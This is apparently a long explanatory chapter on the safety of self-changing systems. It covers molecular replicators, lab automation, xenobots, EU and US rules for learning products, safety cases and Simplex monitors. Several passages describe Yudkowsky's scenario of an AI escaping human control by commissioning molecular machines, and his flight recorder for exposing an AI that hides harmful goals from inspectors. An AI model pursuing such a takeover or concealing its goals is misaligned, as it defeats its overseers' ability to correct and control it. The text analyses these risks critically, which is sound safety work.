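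Manufacturing with machines in a factory is also much safer than using free-living replicators. A free-living replicator would have to carry its own instructions, find its own raw materials and power, and do every step of the manufacturing. A machine in a factory needs none of these abilities. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) compares a machine taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

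Drexler's factories could still multiply exponentially, because they could build more factories. If each took a day to build another, one factory could become a billion in a month. But someone would have to supply every new factory with power, material and space, and could stop the growth by withholding them.

Phoenix and Drexler thought that people could build dangerous replicators, but only with great difficulty and with little reason to do so. They considered weapons made in such factories a bigger worry. Peterson and her co-authors likewise fear deliberate abuse more than accidents. Grey goo is therefore little reason to distrust a well-designed factory, though it is still a reason to care about who, or what, designs the factory's products.

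### When the product evolves

A product can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection only if it copies itself. A chair made in a molecular factory doesn't copy itself, but Drexler's assembler would, and an error in copying its instruction tape would pass to every later copy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reserves "self-replication" for copying that is as exact as possible and uses "self-reproduction" for imprecise copying that may include inherited variation.

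If the tape held 100 million bits and the machine miscopied one bit in a trillion, only one copy in 10,000 would contain a new error. That would still be about 6.9 million of the 68.7 billion copies made in ten hours. Nearly all the errors would do nothing or break the machine, but the few that helped it copy itself would spread.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, tried to rule this out in guidelines for developers. The June 2000 version only "discouraged" evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems. By 2004, the institute wanted manufacturers to use no self-replicating machines, and wanted any that did exist to be incapable of evolving.

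Several proposed safeguards limit copying. A machine might depend on an artificial "vitamin", a component that doesn't exist in nature, so that it couldn't reproduce outside the factory. Or it might carry no blueprint and build only from broadcast instructions, so that its copies would inherit no instructions.

For machines that do carry a blueprint, the guidelines are meant to prevent inherited variation. The blueprint is encrypted so that any copying error scrambles all of it. All 6.9 million faulty copies would then contain gibberish and could build nothing. The choice of encryption matters because, with some ordinary kinds, one wrong bit in the encrypted blueprint changes only one bit of the decoded blueprint, so the machines could still evolve.

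The guidelines include no direct measure against selection, and selection could even remove one of the safeguards they suggest, a termination date after which devices stop working. If 1,000 of the tape's 100 million bits encode that date, about 69 of the 6.9 million errors would fall in those bits. A machine whose timer no longer worked would keep making copies after the others had stopped, so its descendants would take over. The incubator's sensor check disappeared because it was a slight disadvantage, and a termination date is a far bigger one. The date protects people from evolution only if something else, such as the scrambling code, already stops the timer from mutating.

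These are sensible engineering ideas, but no one has tested them on a molecular replicator, because none exists. Following them was also voluntary. In the 2004 version, companies score themselves from 0 to 5 on each of eight items. A company whose machines could evolve freely could score zero on that item and still report 35 out of 40. Jacobstein admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls.

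The guidelines also mainly cover the machines, with little on what writes their instructions. A broadcast system could satisfy the rule against evolution while a self-improving AI rewrote the broadcast every hour. What the machines built could then change with every transmission, and one bad transmission would reach all of them at once.

### When the controller evolves

An evolved controller for a sealed molecular factory, scored on good parts per hour, might produce a toxic by-product that the score ignores. The factory's speed makes this worse, because an arm that places a million molecules per second will place ten million more if a person takes ten seconds to notice a fault and cut the power. The seal might limit the damage to a spoiled batch, so the seal and the power switch should be beyond the AI's control.

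In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an AI that thought much faster than people would find human hands and factories intolerably slow, and would look for a way to act at closer to its own speed. His main example is molecular manufacturing. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and would have the equivalent of about 2,700 years to think while it waited a day for a delivery.

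In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI first gets good enough at predicting how molecules behave to design simple molecular machines. It then persuades or pays people to make them, and those people don't know what the machines are for. Those machines build better ones, and so on, until the AI no longer needs people. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week. If so, people could not respond in time, because they would have to recognise the danger before it left any obvious trace.

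Even people who take the scenario seriously see that it is hard to believe. *Here is an example of a way that something could kill everyone*, a forum comment that quotes the passage, calls it "very bizarre" for an audience of executives or policymakers. A forum post, *For FAI*, says such arguments gloss over the physics.

One weak point is the physics, because Smalley's short list of reliable reactions would limit an AI as much as a person. Another is the number of experiments. Suppose a working assembler takes 100 rounds of work, each with three days of thinking and three days in the laboratory. A human team would need 600 days. An AI that thought a million times faster would still need 300, because the laboratory work would take just as long. To finish in a week, it would have to succeed within two rounds.

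Yudkowsky could reply that a much more intelligent AI would learn more from each experiment, and would need slow ones only until it had built its first fast machine. That is possible in principle, but nobody knows how many rounds of slow experiments would come first. One early step provides a little evidence. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made it possible to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, and AI now helps to design new ones. Six years later, this has greatly helped biologists but has not led to an assembler. AlphaFold isn't an agent with plans of its own, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it suggests that the later steps are harder than his account implies.

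Yudkowsky's argument also depends on what an AI can do, not on how it was made. A system designed by hand would be just as dangerous if it had the same abilities and goals. Self-improvement matters because it might produce those abilities quickly, with goals nobody had checked. A rule against giving such an AI control of a molecular factory wouldn't be enough, because the AI in his scenario gets one by itself.

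### Moving single atoms

A scanning probe microscope has a tip sharp enough to detect individual atoms on a surface, and it can also push them around. In 1990, IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The work is slow and fiddly, partly because the last few atoms of the tip shift unpredictably, so a movement that worked an hour earlier may fail.

Learning software can adjust to these shifts. In 2020, Leinen and colleagues in Germany used a reinforcement learning program to peel flat organic molecules out of a layer on a silver surface. If the tip moved the wrong way, the bond between tip and molecule broke and the molecule fell back. The program learned which paths kept the bond intact. In 2022, Chen and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland trained a program to drag silver atoms to chosen positions, and it built a pattern of 42 atoms on its own. By 2025,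 another group that included Aalto researchers had automated a simple chemical reaction, removing bromine atoms from hundreds of individual molecules on a gold surface.

These programs learn while controlling matter at the atomic scale, but nobody has reason to fear them. The instrument shows at once whether an atom has moved to the right place, and a mistake can at worst damage the tip or spoil the sample. The amount of matter moved is also tiny. Working nonstop at one atom per minute, a machine would need about 1,900 years to place the billion atoms in Drexler's replicator, while his proposed arm would need 17 minutes.

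### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next one. The laboratory works with powders and liquids in ordinary quantities, so it cannot control individual molecules.

The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which heats mixtures of powders to make new solid materials. In 2023, its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The laboratory's software used X-ray measurements to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, and the critics thought it had often misread them, sometimes mistaking a known material for a new one. The robots seem to have worked well, but the scoring was faulty, as it was for Feldt's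 aircraft controllers.

Since then the laboratories have become faster and have begun to use language models. In 2025, a team at North Carolina State University described a system that measures chemicals continuously as they flow through it and collects at least ten times as much data as earlier methods. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had chosen more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The best cut production costs by 40%. People still had to prepare and load materials.

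Most such laboratories improve their experiments but not the software that plans them, so they are not self-improving AI in the full sense. Making one self-improving would take only a small change, since an agent could save lessons between rounds, as the coding agents in earlier tests did. A hazard could then arise well before anyone builds an assembler. If a laboratory scores its products only on cost or yield, nothing in the scoring rules out a toxic one, and the laboratory can make enough of it to hurt someone.

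### Xenobots

Of these systems, only xenobots have bodies designed by an evolutionary algorithm. In 2020, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues at the University of Vermont and Tufts University used one to design clumps of frog cells that could move. The algorithm varied the arrangement of passive skin cells and contracting heart cells, and a simulator scored each design by how far it travelled. The team discarded designs that stopped working when the simulated conditions varied slightly, then built some of the remaining designs by hand from living cells. These xenobots were less than a millimetre wide, moved slowly and lived for about a week on the energy already in their cells.

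The xenobot designs that did best in simulation didn't always move as predicted once the team built them, which is unsurprising given Thompson's circuit. But a xenobot swimming in the wrong direction is harmless while it is in a dish.

In 2021, the same group reported that xenobots could make more xenobots. As they moved around a dish of loose frog cells, they pushed the cells into piles, and some piles grew into new xenobots. Ordinary round xenobots reproduced this way for at most two generations. The evolutionary algorithm found that C-shaped parents gathered cells better and could extend this to up to four generations.

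Xenobots, the self-copying living robots that sounded like grey goo in news reports, lack most of what evolution needs. The C-shaped parents had round offspring, so they didn't pass on the shape that made them good at copying. Copying also stopped when people stopped supplying loose cells, much as a replicator that depends on the Foresight Institute's artificial vitamins should stop without them. All the selection took place inside a computer, and the finished xenobots didn't improve further.

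Xenobots can do things that nobody designed. In 2025, Pai, Levin and colleagues studied simpler xenobots made only from skin cells, without an evolved shape. Many genes were more active than in the same cells in a frog embryo, including some connected with hearing, and the xenobots changed how they moved when the researchers played sounds to them. The original simulator couldn't have predicted this, because it modelled cells as soft blocks that push against one another and didn't model genes.

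## What do current rules say about systems that change after release?

The Foresight Institute's guidelines on self-copying machines were voluntary and applied to no product on the market. Makers of factory machinery, medical devices and aircraft must satisfy regulators before selling a product, and some of those regulators now have rules for products that keep learning after they are sold. These rules rarely distinguish evolved software from other software. They mostly cover what may change after release and who must approve it.

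### Self-evolving machinery

From 20 January 2027, new machines sold in Europe, from chainsaws to factory robots, will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give the original date of 14 January. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the correction that changed it.

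Manufacturers can declare for themselves that most machines comply. Six categories always need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Four cover machines with familiar hazards, such as the lifts that hold up cars in repair shops. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Both apply only when the learning system protects people, for instance by stopping a saw when a hand comes near the blade. A robot that learns to stack boxes faster falls outside them if a separate system that does not learn keeps people out of its reach.

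The criteria for this list come close to recognising developmental risk. A category of machine must present a serious inherent risk, which depends partly on how severe and how reversible the harm would be. It can then qualify if similar serious accidents keep happening. It can also qualify if nobody is sure how to assess the risks of a new technology, so a type of machine can be listed before it has hurt anyone.

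A machine that passes the inspection still faces limits on what it may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in advance, and the machine must not make changes to its own settings or rules that could create a hazard, even while learning. A self-evolving control system must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. In a modest version of Yudkowsky's flight recorder, the system must be able to record its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep each record for a year.

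An industrial oven with two capped settings, like the incubator's, could meet these conditions, but one with a million changing weights probably couldn't. The regulation therefore seems to allow tightly limited learning in safety functions and to rule out most other learning there, although it doesn't explicitly ban it.

One weakness is that the risk assessment has to cover only those hazards of the machine's "intended evolution" that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. Most of the failures that researchers have reported in evolved programs were surprises. Another weakness is the narrow definition of a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it makes the machine more dangerous, and the remedy involves new guards or similar physical protection. If a robot learns to swing its arm faster near workers, and resetting its software solves the problem,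 the change doesn't meet the definition. It would still break the rule against hazardous changes, but that rule can't be enforced unless somebody notices the change.

In *Smart but Safe*, Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer, two legal scholars at Chemnitz University of Technology, found similar gaps in the rules that protect workers. They are particularly concerned about maintenance and conversion work, when employees and outside contractors deal with adaptive machines in unusual situations.

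### The dispute over frozen models

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and specialists disagree about whether the term covers a neural network that stopped learning before release. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) interpret it as covering only systems that keep learning in use. They work for German federal agencies and the Fraunhofer research organisation.

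Intertek (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that a trained network's behaviour evolved during training and is unpredictable whether or not the network is still learning. On this reading, almost every safety component that uses machine learning needs an outside assessment. Intertek sells certification services, so it would benefit if manufacturers agreed.

The wording favours the narrow reading. If training before release were enough, "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The duty to assess a machine's intended evolution during its life also makes little sense for a model that can't evolve. Intertek has a better argument about safety, because a frozen network is just as hard to interpret as one that keeps learning, although it is easier to test.

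In practice, the two readings will often lead to the same result. A frozen camera system that detects hands near a saw belongs to another category, devices that detect people. Its maker can avoid an outside assessment only by fully applying official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards cover the AI requirements only partly. Until more complete standards exist, many makers of frozen systems will need an assessment by a notified body anyway.

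A frozen program produced by evolutionary search might fall outside the self-evolving categories. Wolny and colleagues point out that these categories mention only machine learning, and a few readable lines of evolved code may not count as machine learning.

Official guidance could settle the matter in practice, but it is late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission had released four chapters of its guide by mid-November 2026, on subjects such as seat belts, vibration and protection against tampering. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The finished guide won't be legally binding, as the Commission confirmed at the April meeting, so a court could reject its interpretation.

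Wolny and colleagues' more basic criticism is that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the EU's AI Act explains why a machine that meets all its requirements would be safe.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines AI systems to include those that can adapt once they are in operation. Medienanstalt RLP's *Begriffsbestimmungen* (2025) reproduces the definition in German.

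The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, if that product needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "safety component" broadly enough to include software that makes a gas boiler more efficient, if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though nobody intended it as a safety device. The draft treats drift in performance as a possible failure.

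Three provisions of the Act matter most for systems that keep learning after release. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems of this kind to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This covers the false alarms that came true because doctors gave up on the patients. It may not cover accurate warnings that lead doctors to save patients and so distort the model's next training data, because those warnings aren't biased.

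Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change. A change to a learning system doesn't count as substantial if the maker fixed it in advance and documented it for the original assessment. This exception also covers changes in performance, so the maker has to state beforehand how well the system will work after learning. That is feasible for the incubator's two capped numbers. An agent that rewrites its own tools could produce changes that its maker never described, and each one that affected compliance would need a new assessment.

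The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses that the Act lists separately | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Older products get further relief. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a ventilator model in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It is debatable whether a ventilator that learns has changed its design, because its weights are different but it is still doing what its designers built it to do. A manufacturer would have reason to argue that the design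 hasn't changed, since the exemption would then continue.

The amendment also removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For the first year and a half that the regulation applies, learning machines may therefore have to meet only its existing limits. Medical devices stay under the AI Act, but the Commission can limit the Act's overlapping requirements, including those in Article 15, where medical device law gives at least equal protection. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that a product doesn't need an outside assessment just because it contains high-risk AI, if the law for that product lets manufacturers rely on standards instead. This exception is unlikely to help a device that treats patients automatically, because EU medical device law puts closed-loop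 treatment systems in its highest risk class.

The amendment mentions evolved software indirectly. Notified bodies will need approval for each type of AI they assess, and the official list of types includes systems based on "search and optimisation" as well as systems that learn from their environment. Assessing evolved controllers may therefore require different expertise from assessing chatbots. The list affects who does the assessment but doesn't make the assessment stricter.

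### Change plans for American medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that the FDA has authorised in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

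A plan has three parts. In the first, the manufacturer describes each intended change and says whether people or software will carry it out. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and delivering the update. The third is an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new review, provided it follows the protocol. For example, it can retrain a model on data from more patients or adapt it to another make of sensor. It can't use the plan to give the device a different intended use, and rewriting the plan generally requires another application. The FDA also wants the changes to be specific enough to test, so a manufacturer can't just promise to install whichever version scores best.

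A 2019 FDA discussion paper used the example of an intensive care alarm that detects when a patient becomes unstable. Suppose the manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the alarm to reduce false alarms. Before each update, the manufacturer must test the new version on 400 recorded emergencies it has not used before and show with 95% confidence that the alarm catches at least 90% of emergencies.

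| Update | Emergencies caught | False alarms per patient per day | Allowed under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 95% | 5 | Already approved |
| Retrained version A | 376 of 400 (94%) | 3 | Yes: the 95% confidence interval starts at about 91% |
| Retrained version B | 368 of 400 (92%) | 2 | No: the interval starts at about 89% |
| Version C, which predicts instability 15 minutes ahead | 384 of 400 (96%) | 3 | No: predicting is a new use |

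Version C has the best detection rate and may well be the most useful of the three. The manufacturer would still have to apply for a new review, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm and the FDA has reviewed only the alarm.

If the plan allowed each version to be up to half a percentage point worse than the previous one, twelve monthly updates could lower detection from 95% to 89% without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum detection rate would prevent this.

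The guidance allows software to install updates automatically, so a device could learn while in use, provided the manufacturer's plan specifies in advance what the device may learn and how each result will be tested. The FDA's 2022 clearance of the Omnipod 5 insulin pump shows that the agency accepts learning within limits.

### Learning in flight

Civil aviation authorities have so far avoided the question of systems that learn in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish training before approval and stay frozen afterwards.

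The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety in the same year. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats the two as different problems for safety assurance. It doesn't provide a way to certify learning AI.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly developing a process for certifying AI in aircraft, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before release and don't change in service. An airline could still collect data in flight, but engineers would have to train a new version on the ground and get it approved before it flew.

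Under the July amendment, European aviation rules on AI safety components will have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. Those requirements include the one on feedback loops, so aviation law may eventually address learning in service too. The European Union left the details to later rules, and the amendment does not oblige regulators to approve an aircraft that learns.

Airlines can usually wait for the next approved version because, unlike an army, they have no enemy adapting to them.

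### Industrial control

IEC 61508, the standard with the strict rule about evidence from past use, covers electronic safety systems across industry, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It ranks safety functions by four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. For a system in continuous use, level 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

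The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above. It gives the same advice about "dynamic reconfiguration", in which a system rearranges its own software while running. Developers may still use a technique the standard advises against, but should explain why and get the assessor to agree. Neither entry was written with today's neural networks in mind, though an agent that rewrites its own code would fit the description of dynamic reconfiguration quite well.

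When developers change safety software, they have to analyse the effects and go back to whichever stage of development the change affects. They can't do this for a controller that changes itself every few minutes.

Frozen neural networks are also difficult to approve under this approach. DGUV Forum (2025), a journal of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says that classical methods can't rigorously prove that an AI system is safe. The system may give the same answer every time to the same input, but tiny changes in its circumstances can make it seem unpredictable.

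ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety together and sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but developers can identify other methods to compensate. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. The document also accounts for how people use the AI, because a system that only helps engineers with design work poses a different risk from one that shuts down a reactor.

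Under this scheme, the two-number incubator controller would probably be in Class I, and a small frozen network in Class II. A system that rewrites itself without limits would seem to belong in Class III. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. Wolny and colleagues describe ISO/IEC TS 22440 as its follow-up, and say the group that maintains IEC 61508 is leading the work on both.

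### Which rules allow open-ended learning?

None of these regimes clearly permits open-ended learning in a critical role, but few ban it outright. The Machinery Regulation and the FDA's plans require manufacturers to set limits that an open-ended learner couldn't stay within, and the aviation authorities haven't created a route to approval. In some jurisdictions, a manufacturer that could show such a system was safe might therefore not need a change in the law.

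Most of these rules also apply to the whole product, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid them by arguing that the model inside an agent is frozen if the agent edits its own memory.

Weapons are the main exception to these rules, since the EU's Machinery Regulation excludes them and the AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machinery designed for temporary research use in laboratories, which could include early attempts at molecular manufacturing.

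| Sector | Frozen model | Planned change | Open-ended learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery in the EU | Allowed; specialists dispute whether it always needs outside assessment | Allowed within limits that rule out hazards | Effectively excluded from safety functions |
| High-risk AI in EU medical devices, from August 2028 | Allowed after assessment | No new assessment if the original one covered the change | No explicit ban, but unplanned changes that affect compliance need a new assessment |
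| Medical devices in the US | Allowed after FDA review | Allowed under an authorised plan | No route under a change plan |
| Civil aviation | Guidance and standards in development | New version needs approval before use | Outside current guidance |
| Industrial control | Hard to justify with classical methods | Allowed after analysis and renewed checks | IEC 61508 advises against self-reconfiguration at level 2 and above |

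## What would have to be shown before such a system is given control?

To put a learning system in a critical role, a manufacturer needs a safety case that stays valid while the system learns. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace and car companies have since adopted them, mostly for machines that don't change between approvals.

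In an invented example, a pump gives norepinephrine to patients in septic shock. It measures blood pressure through a thin tube in an artery and sets a new dose every minute. Its controller is a neural network that predicts the pressure five minutes after each possible dose and picks the dose with the best predicted pressure. Each night, a computer retrains several versions of the network on the day's records from the hospital's 50 pumps, scores them in a simulator and installs the best one.

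### The claims and the doubts

In their safety case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build each case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a set of facts, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them to the claim. If a claim is too broad to test, they split it into smaller ones and add a "side claim" that the smaller ones together are enough to establish the original.

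The top claim for the pump might be that, in adults with septic shock at this hospital, it gives an uncorrected unsafe command less than once in 100,000 hours. An unsafe command is a dose that would push the patient's average blood pressure below 50 or above 100 millimetres of mercury if nothing stopped it. With 50 pumps in constant use, this rate would allow about four uncorrected unsafe commands a year. Someone would have to argue that this is acceptable, probably by comparing it with how often nurses make similar mistakes when they adjust pumps by hand.

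| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned controller gives an unsafe command less than once in 100 hours | Tests on unseen patient records, and a trial in which the pump ignores its commands | The records include too few patients who suddenly got worse |
| A safety monitor blocks 999 of every 1,000 unsafe commands | Thousands of unsafe commands that testers planted | The controller now makes mistakes of a kind nobody planted |
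| After the monitor steps in, a simpler controller keeps the patient out of danger | Bench tests and years of use | This patient responds to the drug more slowly than the designers assumed |
| Every update leaves the other claims true | Tests of each version and a way to restore the old one | The new version is worse in a way the tests don't measure |

Bloomfield and colleagues call such doubts defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log showing that the monitor let several unsafe commands through. An undercutting defeater only removes the reason for believing the claim. For example, if the testers planted their unsafe commands in the same simulator that the designers used to build the monitor, the test no longer shows that the monitor is good, although it may be.

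The side claim is the easiest part to overlook. It has to establish that the monitor is no more likely to miss this controller's mistakes than those in the test, and learning can make that false.

### The learned controller

The manufacturer could use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, for the controller itself. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage provides part of the safety case, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

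One example is a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. In the scoping stage, engineers work out what the car needs, regardless of the technology used. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In the requirements stage, the engineers turn these targets into a single score that combines all three kinds of error and must be at least 0.90. The network must also reach that score in rain, fog and glare, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.

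This translation can easily omit a safety requirement. Suppose the pump's engineers require an average prediction error of no more than 4 mmHg. A network that is wrong by 3 mmHg in 95% of its predictions and by 23 mmHg in the rest meets the requirement, even if all the larger errors occur in patients whose pressure is collapsing. The engineers would need a separate requirement for falling pressure.

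In the data stage, the developers have to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the pump, relevance and accuracy are manageable to show because the records come from the same hospital and sensors. Completeness is harder to show because the nightly records contain only the doses the current controller chose. If it never gives a high dose to a certain kind of patient, the next version can't learn from the records what a high dose would do to such a patient.

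Verification then tests the network on data excluded from training, and the deployment stage checks that it still meets the original requirements inside the real machine.

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before release, and not for large language models. The pump's network also learns from labelled examples, but it continues to do so every night after release. Each new version needs at least its own data checks, training record, verification and deployment checks, and software would have to do most of this work overnight. The safety case therefore has to cover the checking software as well as the network.

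### Sorting the updates

Some updates threaten the safety case more than others. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) sorts the changes a system can make to itself into four types by their effect on the safety case. Its example is a water heater that becomes dangerous if its water stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds. The same types apply to the pump.

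| Type | Example for the pump | What the safety case needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It learns when syringes usually run out and reminds nurses earlier | An argument that the reminders can't affect the dose |
| I | It switches between ten fixed settings | Tests before release showing that every setting is safe for every patient in the operating envelope |
| II | It switches to a faster setting that is safe only for patients whose response is steady | The same tests for such patients, plus evidence during use that this patient is one of them |
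| III | It retrains its network | Evidence that the automatic checks are good enough, then new results for every update |

A Type II change shrinks the system's operating envelope. Diemert and Weber's heater can switch to a more aggressive setting once it has measured cold, fast-flowing water for long enough, but that setting may be unsafe if the water later warms up. A patient's response to a drug is likely to change much sooner than a town's water supply, so a pump that made Type II changes would have to keep checking whether its assumptions still held.

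Learning does not by itself make a change Type III. A system that learns which of ten tested settings suits a patient is making a Type I change, because engineers have tested every setting it can choose. The incubator with two capped numbers is also Type I, and an insulin pump that adjusts itself within approved limits arguably is too.

For Type III changes, Diemert and Weber accept that nobody can show in advance that every version will be safe, and they rely partly on warning signs during use. Their heater returns to an earlier configuration if its water spends more than 60 seconds in an hour within 5% of the danger limit. The pump could do the same when a patient's pressure spends too long near 50 or 100, although a very sick patient's pressure might stay there whatever the pump does.

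Diemert and Weber also note that an independent safety monitor can turn other changes into Type 0 changes. If a separate device cuts the heater's power at 90 °C, it hardly matters what the rest of the heater learns. This is the most promising route for systems that learn freely, but it works only if the monitor stays independent of what they learn. Diemert and Weber have tested their scheme only on the imaginary heater, and they say this is not enough to show that it works in general.

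### Keeping the case current

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for systems that change often. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Developers support this claim by showing that they followed a formal procedure for changes and can undo them, that the new version is no worse than the old one, and that safety indicators remain within limits set beforehand. They also keep a dated record of who approved each version.

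The template requires that a new version show no statistically significant deterioration from the old one, which is too weak a test for the pump. Suppose the old version makes two serious errors in 400 test cases and the new one makes six. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the difference isn't significant and the update passes. The manufacturer should instead have to show that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin. It should also compare each version with the one that regulators originally approved, because small losses can add up over many updates.

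Lee and colleagues also warn that when a product is built on someone else's language model, the supplier may update the model without consulting or even telling the product's owner. A hospital whose pump depended on such a model could not keep its safety case current, however carefully it managed its own changes.

### The flight recorder

If an update does go wrong, Yudkowsky's flight recorder is meant to show investigators what state the pump was in at the time. It relies on deterministic hardware, which always gives the same results for the same inputs at the same times, so investigators only have to replay every input and code change from a known version.

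A recorder for the pump would need little storage, since a pressure signal of 125 two-byte readings a second takes up 21.6 megabytes a day. Yudkowsky also suggested saving snapshots of the whole system. With one snapshot a night, rebuilding the system's state at any moment takes at most a day's worth of the pump's computing, which a faster computer could do in minutes.

After a death, investigators could replay the patient's last hours with the previous week's network and see whether it would have chosen the same doses. They couldn't be sure that different doses would have saved him, because his pressure would have responded differently to them.

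Yudkowsky imagined using the recorder to expose an AI that developed harmful goals and then hid them from its makers. The recorder would preserve the AI's decision to hide, so the AI would have to fool every inspection tool invented later as well as those that existed at the time. For this to work, the recorder must collect the data before they reach anything the AI controls, and write them to storage that neither the AI nor its makers can alter. Recording must also start with the first version of the AI that can change itself, and the inspectors can't trust any analysis tool that the AI has touched.

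Language-model agents are harder to replay than a pump because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input if the data centre groups its calculations differently. Yudkowsky suggested a less demanding alternative, which was to have the AI write readable summaries of its thoughts to permanent storage. He warned that this helps only if the intention to hide something appears in the summary before the AI acts on it.

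He also thought that a recorder would reduce its owners' anxiety far more than it reduced the risk. That seems fair, since a recorder doesn't prevent bad doses.

### How a safety monitor works

To stop bad doses, the pump needs a safety monitor and something safer to switch to. The best-known design for this is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple trusted controller that performs less well, and a monitor that switches control between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls have a simpler backup based on those of the older 747.

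The monitor intervenes before the patient is in danger, because after that it may be too late for the trusted controller to help. Let *S* be the set of safe states, here those with a pressure between 50 and 100. Let *R* be the smaller set of states from which the trusted controller, if it took over immediately, would keep the patient in *S*. The monitor allows a command only if every state that could result before the next check is in *R*. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

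If the patient starts in *R*, this rule keeps him there for as long as the learned controller is in charge, so the trusted controller can always rescue him. In the ideal case, safety doesn't depend on the learned controller, which could be evolved, opaque or different every hour.

Suppose the trusted controller's doses take *d* minutes to affect the pressure, and the monitor checks every *h* minutes. If the pressure *P* is rising by *s* mmHg a minute and will go on rising until the trusted controller's dose takes effect, the monitor has to switch when

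*P* + *s* × (*d* + *h*) > 100

With *d* = 2, *h* = 0.5 and a rise of 10 mmHg a minute, the monitor switches at 75 mmHg. The faster the pressure rises, the earlier the monitor has to act. A similar rule protects against falling pressure. The monitor should hand control back only when the patient has been well inside *R* for some time, or the two controllers could keep taking over from each other.

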